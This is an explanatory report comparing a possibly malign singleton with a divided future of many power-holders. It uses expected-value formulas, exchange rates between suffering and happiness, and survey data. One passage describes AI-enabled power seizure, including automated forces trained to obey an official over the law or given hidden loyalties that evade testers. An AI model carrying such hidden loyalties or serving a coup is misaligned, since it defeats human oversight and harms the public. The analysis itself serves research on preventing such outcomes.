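# One ruler who might be malign, or a divided future in which some power-holders certainly are

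## What is the choice between one ruler and a divided future?

People who study humanity's long-term future disagree about who should hold power over it. Advanced artificial intelligence may let one person or small group take lasting control of everything, or it may leave control spread over a great many people with different values. The choice between these arrangements affects justice, war and peace, how rich and varied the future could be, and the risk of cruelty. A few people would use great power to make others suffer on purpose. A single ruler might be one of them, while a divided future would certainly give some of them a share of power.

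Two imaginary worlds have the same resources. In the first, one person decides what to do with all of them. That person is probably decent, or at least harmless, but there is a one in a hundred chance that he or she is a sadist, and in that case nobody can do anything about it. In the second, ten thousand people hold equal shares and each does as they like with their own. About one in a hundred of them is a sadist (the rate is only an illustration), so around a hundred sadists hold a share. None of them can take everything, but if the resources include other stars, a single share could be far larger than anything a dictator has ever ruled. Someone who cares above all about preventing suffering might reasonably dread either world, and it isn't obvious which is the worse bet.

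### The basic terms

The first kind of world is usually called a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a short philosophical note, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can fend off any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. Examples would include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could overrule. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

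Singletons include more than the sole ruler of the example. Bostrom stressed that a singleton need not be monolithic and that people with very different aims could live inside one, as they do in a liberal democracy. A world republic that keeps the peace, gives every citizen a share of the stars and then leaves them alone would be a singleton by his definition. But what matters for cruelty is who decides how resources are used, and in this republic each citizen decides how to use their own share. In that respect it resembles the second world, with the addition of an authority that keeps the peace. "Singleton" is therefore more useful here in a narrower sense, in which it means a single decision-maker, either one person or a unified body, with lasting control over the whole future.

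A *divided*, or *pluralistic*, future is one in which many power-holders with different values each control a share of the resources. A *power-holder* is anyone with a real share in deciding how those resources are used. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives an example in which groups settle space and divide it into territories roughly in proportion to the power each had when settlement began.

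A *malign actor* is someone who, given power, would deliberately cause large-scale suffering, whether from sadism, vengefulness or ideology. Hitler is the obvious example. Althaus and Baumann (2020) recount in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that he had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed, and that, according to Albert Speer, he had the film shown repeatedly.

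Althaus and Baumann use a related term, malevolence, which they base on four personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They treat these traits as a matter of degree and call people malevolent only when at least some of the traits are highly elevated. This group largely overlaps with malign actors. But a narcissist who wants only applause may be malevolent in their sense without wanting to hurt anyone, and a fanatic may score low on sadism and still set out to make a hated group suffer. Althaus has also written about fanaticism, listing traits common to Nazism, totalitarian communism and religious fundamentalism, among them moral certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a readiness to use any means. The sources of malignity can also coexist, and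 *What is malevolence?* stresses that dark traits are compatible with sincere moral convictions.

An *s-risk*, or suffering risk, is a risk of "events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* takes this standard wording from a 2016 text. Permanent rule by a sadistic dictator over all reachable space would be such an event. But a future need not be bad on the whole to count as an s-risk. *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* applies the term to an astronomically large population in which 99% are very well off and 1% suffer greatly. The second imaginary world might well end up like that.

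*Downside-focused ethics* covers moral views whose main practical concern is preventing very bad things, above all suffering. Someone who thinks that how badly off people are matters a great deal, and that creating extra happy people matters rather little, would normally hold such a view. Because the essay defines these views by what they prioritize in practice, a person can value happiness highly and still count as downside-focused if they think most of the stakes lie in bad futures.

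The issue is how much a pocket of misery counts against a mostly happy future, and people disagree about that. An upside-focused person, who puts most weight on bringing about very good futures, would rank a paradise with 1% of lives in constant misery close to a flawless one. *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* puts this future about level with today's world continuing unchanged for a weakly downside-focused person. For a strongly downside-focused person, it is well below that, part of the way towards a future of mass suffering.

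### Cruelty, selfishness, error and indifference

Many bad rulers are not malign. A selfish ruler might take everything and leave everyone else poor. A mistaken one might sincerely impose a terrible moral code. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians becoming permanent policy. An indifferent ruler might run an economy on the labour of minds that suffer, without ever asking whether they do.

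Some of these cases could be as bad as deliberate cruelty, or worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes agential s-risks, in which someone with influence over many resources intends the harm, from incidental ones, in which suffering is an unintended consequence of pursuing some other large-scale goal. A third class, natural s-risks, involves no agent. Today indifference probably does far more damage than sadism. *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* gives factory farming as an example of suffering through indifference and animal abuse as an example of sadism. It says sadism may not be a large source of suffering at present, though technology that makes cruelty easier could change this. A conclusion about malign actors alone therefore does not settle whether concentrated power would be good or bad on balance.

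Malign rule still deserves separate treatment because the remedies differ. Autocrats repress people partly to protect their position. 80,000 Hours points out that a ruler whose position was guaranteed forever would lose the rational incentive to torture dissidents, but spite and fanatical ideology would remain. The organisation takes little comfort in this, and adds that secure rulers would also lose any incentive to look after people who had become inconvenient. If the point is right, security might still make a merely selfish tyrant less brutal, though not a malign one, who wants the suffering itself.

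### Why AI makes the choice a live one

Rulers have always depended on other people to collect taxes, guard the palace and fire on crowds, and any of those people may refuse. Other large undertakings also need many people. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Whoever leads such an undertaking has to persuade the people it relies on that it is good, or at least tolerable. AI systems that could do the same work would remove that need.

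They could also change how someone gains power. One route that 80,000 Hours describes is a military coup with automated forces, for instance because their builders trained them to obey an official rather than the law, or because someone gave them a hidden loyalty that testers missed. Another is economic. A company or country with a temporary monopoly on the best AI might grow richer than the rest of the world combined, or might claim the resources of space before anyone else could get there.

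In 80,000 Hours' account, the prospect that a tyranny might never end is more unusual than the seizure of power itself, because AI threatens each of the ways past tyrannies ended. Subjects could strike or rise up, but once machines do all the economic and military work, people have no valuable labour to withhold and no force to use. Tyrants died, and their successors often wanted something else, but a government run by AI systems could go on serving a dead ruler's values indefinitely. Foreign powers could invade or outcompete a bad regime, but a ruler of the whole world has no foreign powers to fear. Bostrom had already suggested in 2005 that a singleton might be "perpetually stable", because surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could stop any internal challenge from forming.

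None of this is certain. AI abilities might level off, or rival developers might catch up with a leader before the lead became decisive. People who hold power now, including voters and the press in democracies, would resist losing it if they saw it happening. People tempted to seize power might also hold back for fear that the AI would turn on them. 80,000 Hours accepts all of these possibilities and calls extreme concentration of power "far from guaranteed", but still thinks it likely enough to be very concerning.

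A division of power could become permanent too. *Beyond Existential Risk* says that people might decide once how to allocate resources beyond Earth, perhaps within the coming century, and never revisit the decision. If territory in space is easy to defend (80,000 Hours is quite unsure that it would be), a malign power-holder who received a share could keep it for as long as anyone else kept theirs. So the cruel minority in a divided future may hold power as permanently as a malign singleton would, though on a smaller scale.

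### Two opposing intuitions

Most people's first thought is that division is safer, and Bostrom explained why. Smaller units such as states can go bad, but when a singleton goes bad, so does the whole civilisation: "All the eggs are in one basket." A world of many states also has ways of limiting the damage, he added. Other states may overtake a ruinous one or intervene in it, some of its people may emigrate, and better-run neighbours offer a model for reform. Althaus and Baumann similarly argue that nobody would be left to check any sadistic tendencies in a permanent global dictator. On this view, division is worth some losses because it rules out a total one.

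The contrary intuition favours a single ruler. *Beyond Existential Risk* predicts that some future actors will try to maximise the good and that a much smaller number will try to maximise the bad. If power is divided among enough people, some of that smaller group will hold a share. A sole ruler who is not malign would leave malign people with no power, and could also ban cruelty everywhere and enforce the ban. A future without torture would be enormously valuable to someone who gives great weight to suffering. In the imaginary case, a single ruler offers a 99% chance of that future, while division seems to rule it out unless the other power-holders can agree on a ban and enforce it.

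Both intuitions are sound but incomplete. People who favor division are thinking of the worst outcome, while those who favor concentration are thinking of the best. In the example, sadists get one hundredth of everything on average under either arrangement.

Many people would reject a sole ruler for reasons unrelated to sadism. On some moral views, it is wrong in itself to strip nearly everyone of political power, however kind the ruler. Other considerations favor the opposite conclusion, such as Bostrom's hope that a good singleton could prevent arms races. These considerations matter for any real decision about power, but they do not help determine which arrangement better protects the future from deliberate cruelty.

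Several lines of work come close to that narrower problem. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates how many power-holders with different values would be best for reaching a near-best future. Its *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines trade and compromise between groups with different values, and a companion piece, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, also covers executed threats, meaning harm that someone carries out because another party refused a demand. Althaus and Baumann, and those who have followed them, study how malevolent people reach power and how others might prevent it. AI safety writers have debated whether obedient superintelligent AI would be safer under the control of one person or many. None of this work sets out to compare a possibly malign singleton with a certainly divided future from a downside-focused standpoint.

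### The quantities that matter

The comparison depends on a few numbers, most of which nobody knows well. The chance of malign control, *p*, is the probability that a singleton is malign. In the example it is one in a hundred, but people who fight their way to supreme power may be quite unlike people in general. The counterpart in a divided future is the malign share, *s*, the fraction of resources that malign actors control. This need not equal the fraction of people who are malign, because malign people may be richer or poorer than everyone else. The number of power-holders, *n*, affects the chance that no malign person has any share.

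How bad malign control is depends on two quantities. The exchange rate, *r*, is how many units of happiness it takes to outweigh one equal-sized unit of suffering; some authors call it the N-ratio. It is a moral judgement, and people differ enormously over it. Intensity, *e*, is an empirical matter. It is how much suffering a malign actor produces from a unit of resources, relative to the happiness a benign actor produces from it. Multiplying *r* by *e* gives the combined weight, *k*, which is the moral loss from a unit of resources under malign control when the gain from a unit under benign control is 1. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, and a sadist produces suffering twice as efficiently as a kind person produces happiness, then *k* is 20, and each unit the sadist controls cancels the good from twenty units controlled by kind people.

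Restraint and duration are harder to express as a single number. In the second world, neighbours might pay the hundred sadists to stop, force them to stop, or ignore them. Either arrangement might also turn into the other, if a ruler gives power away or one power-holder takes over the rest.

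## How can the two options be compared?

The most direct method is to calculate the expected value of each option, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The formulas below are original to this report, though some of the ideas added to them later come from Forethought's papers. The formulas start from assumptions that are plainly too simple.

### The basic formula

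All the resources of the future count as one unit. The future is worth 1 if a benign actor controls the whole unit, −*k* if a malign actor does, and 0 if the universe is empty, where *k* is the combined weight. For now, anyone who isn't malign counts as benign, and smaller holdings count in proportion. A benign actor with a tenth of the resources therefore adds 0.1, and a malign actor with the same share subtracts 0.1*k*.

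In the divided future, malign actors hold a share *s* and everyone else holds the remaining 1 − *s*. Its value is:

(1 − *s*) − *ks*

A singleton is all or nothing. The ruler is benign with probability 1 − *p*, which gives a future worth 1, and malign with probability *p*, which gives a future worth −*k*. The expected value is:

(1 − *p*) − *kp*

Subtracting the singleton's value from the divided future's leaves the advantage of division:

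(*p* − *s*)(1 + *k*)

The factor 1 + *k* appears because moving one unit of resources from benign to malign control removes good worth 1 and adds harm of size *k*.

Suppose malign actors would hold 1% of a divided future and *k* is 10. The divided future is worth 0.99 − 0.10, or 0.89. If a singleton has a 5% chance of being malign, it is worth 0.95 − 0.50, or 0.45, so division is much better. If the chance is only 0.1%, the singleton is worth 0.999 − 0.01, or 0.989, so concentration is better.

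Changing *k* cannot reverse either result, because 1 + *k* is always positive. Division is ahead whenever *p* is larger than *s* and behind whenever *p* is smaller. If *p* is again 5% and *k* rises to 1,000, the divided future is worth −9.01 and the singleton −49.05. Both are far worse than an empty universe, but division is still ahead, and its lead has grown from 0.44 to about 40. On these assumptions, someone who gives suffering overwhelming weight and someone who weighs it equally with happiness could disagree about whether the future is worth having and still agree on which option is better.

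### A ruler picked by lot

Suppose a lottery picks one of the ten thousand shareholders in the earlier example and gives that person everything. The chance of picking a sadist equals the sadists' share of the population, so *p* equals *s* and the two options have the same expected value. If 1% of people are sadists and *k* is 10, both options are worth 0.89. If some people hold larger shares than others, the expected values are still equal as long as the lottery gives each person tickets in proportion to their share.

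This equivalence appears in another form in voting theory, where *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) treats a lottery over several outcomes, a timetable that alternates between them and a budget split among them as one mathematical object. In the paper's model, each of *n* voters owns 1/*n* of the decision, so a fair rule must give every voter an outcome he or she likes at least 1/*n* of the time, or with a probability of at least 1/*n*. A stricter standard extends this to groups, so that if 10% of voters have identical tastes, they get something they like at least 10% of the time. Both standards are met by a variant of random dictatorship in which each voter assigns 1/*n* of the probability, or of the budget, to whichever outcomes he or she likes that have the most support from other voters.

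Rules of this kind protect minorities from the majority, and that would include a minority of sadists. Giving the 1% either a hundredth of the resources or a hundredth of the chance of ruling is fair by the rule's own standard.

The equivalence holds only for people who value a 10% chance of getting everything exactly as much as a guaranteed 10% share. Aziz and colleagues assume this about their voters, but they have in mind small, frequent decisions, such as when a club should meet. A club that draws lots every week will eventually satisfy most people's preferences. A lottery for control of the future would happen once, and afterwards the world would be worth either 1 or −10, never the expected 0.89. *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* (Aziz, Lederer and colleagues, 2024) notes that theorists of random voting try to leave as little to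 chance as possible, because people judge a lottery by its final outcome, whereas fairness in dividing a budget means spreading the money widely. How much the difference between a lottery and a guaranteed share should matter here depends on one's attitude to risk, which expected value ignores.

The lottery is a useful baseline, even though nobody expects a world ruler to be chosen that way. With it as the baseline, anyone who prefers one arrangement because it keeps power from malign people has to explain why *p* would differ from *s*.

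### When one world produces more good

The comparison so far assumes that benign people would achieve equally good results in both worlds. But a kind, unimaginative ruler might waste most of what the future could offer. Thousands of kind people with different ideas might do much better, or might quarrel and do worse.

Let *g_P* be the expected total good in the divided, or pluralistic, future, and *g_C* the expected total good when power is concentrated in a singleton. On this scale, 1 now stands for the good that would result if benign people used every resource as well as possible. The combined weight *k* must use the same scale. If benign people ordinarily achieve a tenth of the best possible result, a malign actor who does ten times as much harm as benign people ordinarily do good has a *k* of 1, not 10.

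The divided future is now worth *g_P* − *ks*, the singleton is worth *g_C* − *kp*, and the advantage of division is:

(*g_P* − *g_C*) − *k*(*s* − *p*)

Here *k* can change the ranking. Suppose the divided future is expected to achieve half of the possible good and a singleton only a tenth, while malign actors would hold 1% of the divided future and a singleton has a 0.1% chance of being malign. The divided future then has 0.4 more expected good and 0.009 more expected malign control, so it is better only if *k* is below (*g_P* − *g_C*)/(*s* − *p*) = 0.4/0.009, or about 44. At a *k* of 10, the divided future is worth 0.4 and the singleton 0.09. At a *k* of 100, the divided future is worth −0.5 and the singleton 0, so the singleton is better.

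In the opposite case, a singleton would probably do more good but is also more likely to be malign. Suppose *g_C* is 0.6, *g_P* is 0.4, *p* is 5% and *s* is 1%. Concentration then brings 0.2 more good and 0.04 more malign control, so it is better only when *k* is below 5. If *k* is 10, division scores 0.3 and concentration scores 0.1.

| More expected malign control | More expected good | Better option |
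|---|---|---|
| Divided future | Divided future | Division below the critical *k*, singleton above it |
| Divided future | Singleton | Singleton at every *k* |
| Singleton | Divided future | Division at every *k* |
| Singleton | Singleton | Singleton below the critical *k*, division above it |

In every row, putting more weight on suffering favours the option with less expected malign control. Someone with a very high *k* therefore needs to know little more than whether *p* is larger than *s*, while someone with a moderate *k* also needs to estimate how much good each world would produce.

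However, small changes in the inputs can change the critical value a lot. In the example that gave 44, increasing the singleton's chance of being malign from 0.1% to 0.9% raises the critical value to 400, because the two options then differ so little in malign control. If *p* and *s* are equal, there is no critical value, and the world with more expected good is better however much suffering counts.

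### Why the amount of good might differ

Variety alone does not raise the average. Among ten thousand people, one may well have an excellent plan for the galaxy. In a divided future that person would control only a ten-thousandth of it, while a lottery for a single ruler would pick them one time in ten thousand, so the expected good is the same. *g_P* and *g_C* can differ only if people who share power affect one another, by trading, arguing, cooperating or fighting, or if rulers differ from people in general.

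The comparison also depends on how hard the best outcomes are to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that a future can be rich, free and pleasant and still miss most of what was possible because of a single mistake. People might treat digital minds as property, for instance, or fill space with beings who feel bliss but have nothing else that makes a life good. In one of their illustrations, a future's value is the product of several factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03, and even a future better than three quarters of the alternatives scores only 0.034. If this is roughly right, a benign ruler's future could easily score far below 1.

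A ruler might avoid such mistakes by working out what is best and then wanting to do it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* reports that a surprising number of readers of its drafts expected nearly everyone to do this under good conditions. They therefore thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly great future. On that view, *g_C* might be nearly as high as *g_P*.

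One argument in its favour is that selfish wants are limited. Someone a billion times richer than anyone alive today could satisfy every personal wish and still have almost everything left to spend on others. But people might want unlimited numbers of galaxies, copies of themselves or shrines to themselves. Today's billionaires also give away relatively little. By Forethought's figures, they hold about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. That is only weak evidence, since nobody has yet had wealth on that hypothetical scale.

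Superintelligent advice might help a ruler see moral errors, but rulers choose their advisers, and politicians already tend to choose people who share their outlook. Some rulers might learn what is best and not care. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that a dictator who expected moral knowledge to change his aims might deliberately avoid acquiring it.

A divided future can still do well through trade, even if few people aim at the best outcomes. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* illustrates this with a model of three kinds of power-holder. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with flourishing beings of many kinds. "Rivals" want just as much of the universe for incompatible purposes. "Easygoers", by far the most numerous, care about the Milky Way and its surroundings and hardly at all about what lies beyond. When the resources of space are auctioned, the easygoers bid for nearby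 galaxies and the rest sells at low prices, so the bodhisattvas and rivals divide nearly everything between them.

Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. A lone ruler chosen by lot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a bodhisattva, so the expected good is 0.0001. With a very large number of power-holders, bodhisattvas end up with about half of the distant resources, because almost nobody except the rivals bids against them, and the expected good is 0.5. With exactly 10,000 power-holders, there is about a 14% chance that the group contains neither type, and the expected good is 0.43.

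These rates are guesses. Forethought multiplies rough ranges for how many people are committed enough, reflect in the right way and start from the right intuitions, and gets anything from one bodhisattva in four people to one in a million. The number of rivals for distant space matters as much as these rates. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people with a nearly unlimited appetite for resources as in the whole population. Suppose 1% of people are altruists and every altruist is a bodhisattva. Bodhisattvas would then be about 10% of the bidders for distant space, so the expected good with many power-holders would be about 0.1, compared with 0.01 under a lone ruler who had the same 1% chance of being a bodhisattva. With *s* at 1% and *p* at 0.1%, the critical *k* is then about 10.

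The auction gives distant galaxies to whoever wants them most, and the bidders would include malign people with unlimited appetites. If one person in a hundred were such a bidder and one in 10,000 were a bodhisattva, the malign bidders would buy most of distant space. A market that raises *g_P* might therefore raise *s* as well, so it would be a mistake to combine the high figure for good from one account of the future with the low figure for malign control from another.

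Cooperation could widen the gap further. Suppose everyone values some shared good, such as the welfare of strangers, a thousandth as much as spending on themselves. A lone ruler would never fund it, since each unit spent would return only a thousandth of a unit in satisfaction. But if ten thousand power-holders agreed to contribute one unit each, each would give up 1 and receive 10. Forethought calls such a good a moral public good. In general, no contributor loses from the agreement if the number of contributors is at least 1 divided by the weight each puts on the good. In the same paper, Forethought suggests that power-holders who argue with equals may come to better views than a ruler surrounded by flatterers, and expects most of that benefit to come from having tens or hundreds of power-holders instead of one.

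There are also reasons a singleton might do better. People with different values may fight, or race to claim space in a way that wastes much of it, whereas a single ruler has no rivals. A clumsy division would be wasteful too. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if everyone received an equal share of space but could hardly trade, much of it would go to people with no use for it. Forethought observes that in a democratic version, a majority could ban the things a minority most values. So *g_P* is likely to exceed *g_C* where trade works well and conflict is rare, and less likely otherwise.

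### Assumptions that may fail

All these formulas treat value as linear, so twice the resources produce twice the good or twice the harm. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain that only linear views let each parcel of resources count independently of the others at large scales. Many people instead feel that one solar system full of happy people would achieve most of the good that any future could, while a hell ten times as large would be about ten times as bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* works out what follows if good has an upper limit like this but harm doesn't. Because there are about 10²² star systems within reach, the worst possible future would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. *k* would then be so large that almost nothing but malign control could matter. A limit on good would also break the tie under a lottery slightly in favour of division. The benign majority in a divided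 future would be certain to reach the limit, while a lone ruler might turn out malign and produce no good.

However, the linear assumption can be roughly right even if value has a ceiling. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, including any civilisations elsewhere, then humanity can make only a small difference to the total. A curve is nearly straight over small differences, so Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that such a view would be close to linear in practice.

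The formulas' second assumption is independence, meaning that one person's actions leave other people's resources alone. They would fail if benign power-holders had to spend heavily on defence, or if one person could wreck everything. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that someone could destroy the universe single-handedly. Similarity between power-holders doesn't change the expected malign share. If a thousand generals who trained together seize power, that share is the same as for a thousand strangers with the same individual chance of being malign. But the generals may nearly all be malign or nearly all be decent, so dividing power among them gives much less protection against total capture.

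These formulas also assume that the malign don't interact with anyone else, although threats could give them far more influence than their share suggests. Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* examines one such case in a proposal for a superintelligent AI to act on what humanity would want after reflection. In a note quoted in the discussion of that post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a negotiation in which a dictator is chosen at random if the parties fail to agree. If 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell that is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the random choice has an expected value of 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01 for everyone else, who would rather give up all the resources than face it.

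Finally, the comparison holds *p* and *s* fixed, but shares can change over time. Forethought notes that people who care as much about the distant future as about the present tend to save more, so their share of the total grows. If the malign 1% were more patient than everyone else, their share would rise above 1%.

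## How does the weight given to suffering change the answer?

In the basic formula, giving suffering more weight raises the stakes without changing which arrangement is better. That depends only on whether *p*, the chance of a malign ruler, is larger than *s*, the malign share of a divided future. But the formula assumes that happiness and suffering trade off at a fixed rate, and that a 1% chance of losing everything to malign control is as bad as certainly losing 1% of everything to it. Many people who give suffering special weight would dispute at least one of these assumptions.

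### From equal weight to absolute priority

Classical utilitarians weigh equal amounts of happiness and suffering equally, so their exchange rate, *r*, is 1. Negative utilitarians give suffering some kind of priority. Toby Ord's 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* distinguishes several versions of their view, and Contestabile's *Why I'm (Not) a Negative Utilitarian* (2016) reviews each of them. Knutsson (2016) criticizes Ord for making strong claims without citing published work that challenges them, but the classification is still useful.

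Under *weak* negative utilitarianism, suffering counts for more than happiness, but enough happiness can still outweigh it. Here *r* is a finite number above 1, perhaps 2 or a million, and the formulas work as before.

Under *absolute* negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts. Resources in kind hands have no value of their own, so *r* is in effect infinite, and the answer depends only on how *p* compares with *s*.

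*Lexical* negative utilitarians care about happiness too, but only as a tie-breaker, much as dictionaries sort words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Suppose a lottery among the shareholders picks the ruler, so that *p* equals *s*. An absolute negative utilitarian would be indifferent between the lottery and a divided future, while a lexical one would choose whichever had more expected happiness. Exact ties are very rare outside invented examples, so in practice the two views nearly always agree.

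*Lexical threshold* negative utilitarianism is an intermediate position. *Negative utilitarianism*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as the view that some amount of suffering is so great that no happiness can outweigh it, while happiness can outweigh anything less. Outweighing a headache might take twice as much happiness as suffering, while no amount of happiness could outweigh torture. Since malign actors would aim at the worst kinds of suffering, someone who accepts such a threshold would have to treat nearly everything they did as beyond compensation.

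The usual objection to thresholds is that pain comes in degrees. *Against negative utilitarianism* uses the example of scalding water that someone cools little by little until it is merely unpleasant. With a threshold, there would have to be a point in the cooling where no amount of the slightly milder pain could outweigh the slightly worse pain. Knutsson, quoted in the same post, replies that Ord may have overlooked versions in which extra happiness is worth less and less as the total grows. If the value of happiness levels off, a large enough amount of suffering can outweigh it without any sudden jump in how bad pain is.

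A person can be downside-focused without holding any of these positions. A classical utilitarian who thinks sadists can produce suffering a thousand times as efficiently as kind people produce happiness might worry about malign actors more than a weak negative utilitarian who thinks cruelty is inefficient.

### What exchange rates people accept

One way to measure *r* is to describe a world of happy and miserable people and ask how many must be happy for the world to be worth having. In the first study of *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) put this question to 474 Americans recruited online. Some imagined a world of 1,000 people, each of whom felt either as if they were falling in love or as if they were being tortured. On average, these participants wanted about 76% of the population to be happy before they judged it better for the world to exist. Others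 considered happy and unhappy periods within each life, and their average was 75%, so both versions gave a ratio of about three to one.

Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so the answers may partly reflect intensity rather than moral weight. To separate the two, Caviola and colleagues told 278 new participants that the good and bad experiences were both mild and exactly equally strong. The average answer fell to about 62% for a population and 60% for a life, or roughly 1.5 to 1. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants said that 50% or 51% was enough. People therefore seem to give suffering a modest amount of extra moral weight, though a large minority give it almost none.

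Another of the studies makes it hard to take any single number literally. Its 356 participants used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss, with −1 and +1 for very mild states. They wanted 72% of people to be happy when both states were extreme, and 82% when the happiness was mild and the suffering extreme. But 82 people at +1 and 18 people at −100 add up to −1,718. Read literally, that answer means participants gave suffering about a twentieth of the weight of happiness. When the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild, they wanted 62%, which by the same arithmetic gives suffering more than 160 times the weight. Participants adjusted for intensity in the right direction, but they clearly weren't multiplying the number of people by it.

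People want much higher ratios when they have to bring the suffering about. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports a pilot by the same researchers in which 172 people said when they would press a button to create a new world. On average, they wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. It also cites Brian Tomasik's survey of 99 people, about 45% of whom said that no number of extra happy years of life would make them accept one minute of extreme suffering. Caviola and colleagues describe a 2001 pilot in which all 14 participants refused to inflict a minute of intense pain on one person to give ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure, and 13 said that no number of beneficiaries would change their minds.

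People may be reluctant to press a button because they follow a rule against harming others, not because they believe suffering outweighs happiness by 100 to 1. That rule doesn't help much here, because choosing either a single ruler or a divided future would risk creating victims.

People don't always give suffering more weight than happiness. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 participants about adding one person to a world of a million people in a neutral state. The participants judged adding an extremely happy person to be about as good as adding an extremely unhappy person was bad. Stijn Bruers, an evaluator quoted in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, has only weak confidence in this symmetry. He expects the answer to depend on which other populations people could choose.

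Population size also matters. In one study the Center for Reducing Suffering describes, participants compared civilisations lasting millions of years. They preferred a happy civilisation of 10,000 people to one of 1,000, but on average they preferred a happy civilisation of 1 billion to one of 10 billion. With unhappy civilisations, their preference for the smaller one grew stronger as the numbers rose. The Center concludes that most people would put preventing the worst futures ahead of creating the best ones. It acknowledges that worries about overpopulation may have influenced some answers, although the researchers told participants to assume it was not a problem. Participants did not consider populations large enough to fill galaxies, so we can only guess what exchange rate between happiness and suffering people would accept at that scale.

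### When a divided future is worse than nothing

If malign actors hold a share *s* of the future and suffering has weight *k*, a divided future is worth (1 − *s*) − *ks*, which is negative when *k* exceeds (1 − *s*)/*s*. The break-even value of *k* is 999 if malign actors hold 0.1%, 99 if they hold 1%, and 19 if they hold 5%. Equivalently, for a given *k*, the future is worth having only if their share is less than 1/(1 + *k*).

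The surveys measured almost the same quantity as *k*. Participants who wanted 75% of people to be happy would accept 25% being miserable, which implies a *k* of 3. If malign actors produce suffering no more efficiently than kind people produce happiness, these participants would regard a future with a 1% malign share as well worth having. They would reject it only if malign actors were more than 33 times as efficient. At equal efficiency, the pilot average of 100 to 1 is just past the break-even point for this future.

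The condition is easier to meet if we expect benign people to achieve less. If the expected good in a divided future is *g_P* and the malign share is *s*, the break-even value is *g_P*/*s*. With a malign share of 1%, the break-even value is 50 if benign people achieve half of the possible good, and 10 if they achieve a tenth of it.

Someone who thinks a divided future would be worse than no future at all may still have good reason to choose it over a singleton. With *k* at 1,000, both scored worse than an empty universe under the basic formula, but a divided future scored well above a ruler with a 5% chance of being malign.

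Many people are unsure what their exchange rate should be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that *r* should be 1 and a 10% chance that it should be 1,000. The average is 100.9, which is just high enough to make a future with a 1% malign share bad on balance if *r* alone determines *k*. But that average assumes that a unit of happiness is equally valuable on both views. If a unit of suffering is equally bad on both views instead, happiness is worth 1 on one view and a thousandth on the other, so its average worth is about 0.9 and the combined exchange rate is only 1.1. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss this problem for several ways of comparing moral views, and find that plausible methods can give different answers about which option is best. For the choice between a singleton and a divided future, the problem is serious only when one arrangement has both more expected good and more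 expected malign control, because otherwise both exchange rates lead to the same choice.

### A small certain hell or a small chance of a total one

If a lottery among the ten thousand shareholders picks the ruler, expected malign control is 1% with one ruler or with divided power. Whether the two are equally good to someone who cares about suffering depends on what that person is trying to achieve.

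| Aim | Ruler picked by lot | Divided future | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected suffering | 1% of resources under malign control on average | 1% for certain | Neither |
| Avoid the worst case | Possibly 100% under malign control | Never more than 1% | Division |
| Maximise the chance of no astronomical suffering | 99% chance | No chance | Singleton |

These verdicts assume that nobody restrains the malign minority and that a 1% share is enough to cause astronomical suffering. They also explain why two people who both say their priority is preventing suffering might want opposite outcomes.

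A simple formula, which isn't taken from the literature, connects the three aims. Let the badness of malign control be the malign fraction of resources raised to a power *a*. A divided future with a malign share *s* has a badness of *s* to the power *a*. A malign singleton has a badness of 1, so a singleton with a probability *p* of being malign has an expected badness of *p*. If only suffering counts, division is better when *p* is larger than *s* to the power *a*.

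If *a* is 1, this is the ordinary comparison of *p* with *s*. If *a* is 2, a hell twice as large is four times as bad, so with a malign share of 1%, division is better whenever the ruler has more than a 0.01% chance of being malign. If *a* is one half, a hell four times as large is only twice as bad, so with the same share, division is better only when that chance is above 10%. At very high values of *a*, almost only the worst case matters, and at values close to zero, almost all that matters is whether there is a hell at all.

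At the extremes, both attitudes ignore how much suffering to expect, which leads to conclusions that are hard to accept. A person who cared only about the worst case would choose a divided future in which malign people held a 40% share over a ruler with a one in a trillion chance of being malign. Someone who cared only about the chance of avoiding astronomical suffering would choose a ruler with a 90% chance of being malign over a divided future in which malign people were certain to hold a thousandth of 1%, if even that share would cause astronomical suffering.

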